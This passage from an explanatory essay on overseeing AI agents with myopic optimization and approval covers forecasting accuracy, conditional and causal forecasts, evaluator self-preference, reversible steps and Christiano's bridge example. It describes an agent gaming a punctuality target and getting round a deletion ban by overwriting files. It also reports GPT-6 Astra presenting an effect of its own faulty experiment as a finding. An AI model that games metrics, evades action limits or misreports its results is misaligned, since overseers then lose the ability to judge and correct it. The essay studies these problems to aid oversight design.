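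Combining forecasts helped further. Kokotajlo reports that prediction markets had Brier scores about 20% lower than those of ordinary teams, and that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by another 15% to 30%. For its official forecasts, the project combined its volunteers' answers and then "extremized" the result by moving it further from 50%. Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If two people start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%.

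Extremizing would do little for a greedy agent. If each rating is just an action's chance of success, moving all the ratings away from 50% leaves their order unchanged. Extremizing would affect the agent's choice only when one of the options, such as doing nothing, has a certain outcome.

The project also showed that a designer can identify good forecasters fairly quickly. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried about 15 on average. The two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation over the rest of the two years.

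All of these gains were in short-range forecasts, on questions that stayed open for an average of 109 days and at most 418. According to Kokotajlo, the organizers also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, which excludes the small chances of disaster that an overseer most needs to notice.

Nobody has shown that the gains last over years, and the existing evidence isn't encouraging. In Bernard and Schoenegger's study of effects five to ten years after a programme began, advice on forecasting made no detectable difference. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, but they only matched the specialists on questions that took up to three years to resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Matching specialists in their own fields is still an achievement,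 so some of the skill may well have lasted.

### AI forecasters

An overseer can now use software to get forecasts about as good as a superforecaster's. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters led on its test, ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

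The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

The human side of this comparison is out of date, because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem as a caveat. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

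The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") the same questions at the same time. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Professionals' lead over a team of the best bots (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
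| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A designer who wants a panel of AI advisers should therefore choose the advisers by their track records before averaging their forecasts.

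These results also cover only short periods. Metaculus explains that the spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. AI forecasters also share at least one human blind spot. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and he counts this among their failures. An AI adviser would have confirmed the same mistake for an overseer checking a plan.

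People may also forecast better with an AI assistant than alone. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites a study titled *AI-Augmented Predictions: LLM Assistants Improve Human Forecasting Accuracy*. But an overseer needs the improvement to hold when the assistant helps judge an AI agent's proposal, which the same model may have written.

### From events to effects

Most of these tests are about what will happen, but an overseer has to know what difference an action would make. Alexander writes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. The experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

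A correct answer to a conditional question may still not show that an action causes an outcome, because a third factor can cause both. One remedy is to forecast every combination of the factors that might matter, then compare cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast them all for each proposal, but an AI system could do it with some extra computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies showing how well it works.

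The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization, to test such forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision, and play on many times to measure its effect. Nobody can replay a real policy, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for changes to a fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. It uses data from before each change to estimate what activity would have been without it, and scores forecasts of the effect against that estimate, so any error in the estimate also causes an error in the scores.

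Randomized trials let researchers compare forecasts directly with results. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The models' errors were small across 3,068 effects.

This is promising, but the 3,068 effects come from only 39 papers, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The models could also make small errors and still rank policies in the wrong order.

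### What a stronger predictor may leave out

Even if AI systems or human specialists become excellent at forecasting effects, an overseer who asks them how well the interchange will work still has to decide what "well" means. If the overseer opens a prediction market on whether recorded punctuality will exceed 95%, a trader who works out the punctuality trick can make money by betting that it will. The trader would earn nothing by explaining the trick publicly, and could lose the bet if the overseer then rejected the proposal.

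The market's forecast can therefore be perfectly accurate and still lead the overseer to approve the trick. Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you to act in your interest. More skill can make the problem worse, because a forecaster good enough to foresee the trick would predict a higher score than one who missed it and rated the interchange on its ordinary merits.

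The overseer can ask a question closer to what the town wants, such as whether passengers will report shorter journeys in an independent survey. If traders put 90% on the punctuality target and only 30% on the survey, the gap is a warning that the agent's plan may meet the target without shortening journeys. But somebody has to think of the survey, and the agent may later find a way to improve the survey's results without improving the buses. Another approach is to pay a rival forecaster for any flaw that the overseer accepts as real, much as debate rewards each side for exposing the other's mistakes. The overseer then only has to understand a flaw that somebody else has explained, which is much easier than finding it.

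An AI evaluator may also favour work like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found in a controlled experiment that language models consistently preferred résumés they had written over those written by people or other models, even when the quality was the same.

If one model both proposes and rates the actions, this bias may do little harm as long as it raises all the ratings equally, because the ranking stays the same. But it can change the ranking when a person has proposed an alternative. Suppose the agent's timetable is worth 0.6 and the town planner's is worth 0.7. If the evaluator adds 0.15 to whatever resembles its own work, the agent's timetable gets 0.75 and ranks first. Using a different model as the evaluator should help, though models trained on similar data may share other errors.

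An evaluator also has to interpret evidence correctly. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks taken from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer in. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Like the players in the beer game who blamed their customers, it mistook an effect of its own decision for a fact about the world. An evaluator that does this could reject a good plan because of a badly designed test.

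### Smaller steps and reversible ones

A designer can also reduce how much an overseer has to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A step might be a single message or a single request to a website. Steps can be quite long for a weak agent, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

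Shorter steps help the overseer spot immediate harm, but they can make long-run benefits harder to judge. If the overseer approves the new timetable one route at a time, the first change may only make that route slower, because no other route connects with it at the interchange yet. To approve it, the overseer has to foresee the other 39 changes.

One compromise is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead by itself. If M is the number of later steps that count, the score for an action becomes

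r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹ·r_M + approval,

where the approval covers everything after those steps. With M at 0, this is ordinary MONA. This is a stricter limit than discounting. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still has 12% of its full weight, while with M at 5 it isn't part of the score at all. Some influence can still leak through, because the agent's present choice takes account of how it will act over the next few steps, and those later choices look further ahead in turn. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, but think it is probably less dangerous than optimizing over the whole task.

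Keeping actions reversible helps in a different way, by giving the overseer more time to discover a mistake. Suppose an office agent can't delete files, but can move them to an archive that keeps them for 90 days. If someone misses an important file within a month, the overseer can restore it without having foreseen that anyone would want it. If the file is for an annual tax return, the 90 days may run out before anyone looks for it.

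Farquhar and colleagues mention one such precaution for agents that use computers, a ban on fully deleting files. They warn that such bans work only where people know which actions are risky and the agent has few other ways to get the same result. An agent that can't delete a file might still overwrite it with a blank page. An old bus timetable is easy to restore, but passengers who bought cars in the meantime may not return.

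### How the rating scale sets the risk

A third way is to rate actions lower when their effects are uncertain. In the earlier example with 100 actions, the best familiar action was rated 2.5 with a typical error of 0.5, and the best novel action was rated 5 with a typical error of 2, even though the familiar action was worth twice as much. If the overseer subtracts twice the typical error from each rating, the familiar action gets 1.5 and the novel one gets 1, so the agent chooses correctly. If the overseer subtracts the typical error only once, the ratings are 2 and 3, and the agent still chooses the novel action.

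Disagreement among raters is a convenient measure of uncertainty, but if the raters all miss the same danger, they will agree and the action will get almost no penalty. A large penalty would also rule out most good new ideas.

Christiano's bridge example, from his essay on Arbital, shows that an agent can take a bad risk even if its overseer knows exactly what will happen. The agent, Arthur, accepts a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse because the overseer, Hugh, gives the best action a score of 1 and every other action 0.

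On that scale, Arthur would cross at any risk below 50%. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and a fixed rating w to waiting. If the chance of collapse is p, crossing has an expected rating of 1 − p, so Arthur crosses only if p is less than 1 − w.

| How Hugh rates the actions | Rating for waiting | Arthur crosses if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is best in fact, 0 for the other | 0 if the bridge would hold, 1 if not | 50% |
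| By the stakes, in steps of 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| By the stakes, more finely | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| By the stakes, with a collapse a million times as bad as waiting | 0.999999 | 0.0001% |

An ordinary ten-point scale is therefore too coarse for serious risks. If Hugh deducts the smallest possible amount for waiting, Arthur will accept almost a 10% chance of collapse. If he deducts nothing, Arthur will never cross a bridge, because every bridge has some chance of collapsing. Few people could reliably use a scale with six decimal places. A designer could instead ask Hugh how bad a delay is and how bad a collapse is, and calculate the ratings from his answers.

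Giving Hugh more foresight can make Arthur less safe. If Hugh knew no more than Arthur, he would consider waiting the best action and rate it 1, so Arthur would wait. Arthur crosses only because he expects Hugh to know whether the bridge is sound, and he thinks it probably is. Hugh's rating depends on knowledge that Arthur doesn't have when he chooses.

As Christiano suggested, Hugh can avoid this by rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. To do this, Hugh has to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities he was considering, so the designer needs to show Hugh Arthur's reasoning as well as better forecasts.

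### Asking first

Arthur could also ask Hugh about the bridge, but the rating for asking again depends on the scale. If Hugh gives 1 only to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else, asking always gets 0, because either crossing or waiting without asking would have been quicker. If waiting gets 0.995, asking can get the highest expected rating. Suppose calling Hugh lowers the rating by 0.001. Arthur then has a 99% chance of crossing safely and a 1% chance of having to wait, so asking has an expected rating of about 0.999, compared with 0.995 for waiting and 0.99 for crossing without asking.

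Arthur will ask on these grounds only if he knows he is unsure. Christiano therefore proposed that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to consult him directly, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur can't tell when he is wrongly certain, so the rule has to depend on the stakes rather than on his confidence.

Asking Hugh protects mainly against Arthur's mistakes about him. If the real Hugh wouldn't foresee the collapse either, he will approve the crossing. Asking him then helps only if he uses the delay to learn something new, such as by sending an engineer to inspect the bridge. He can't do that for every request. The professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that an overseer may check very little when requests are frequent. A designer therefore has to reserve the questions for actions that could do serious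 or permanent harm, and somebody has to recognize those actions in advance.
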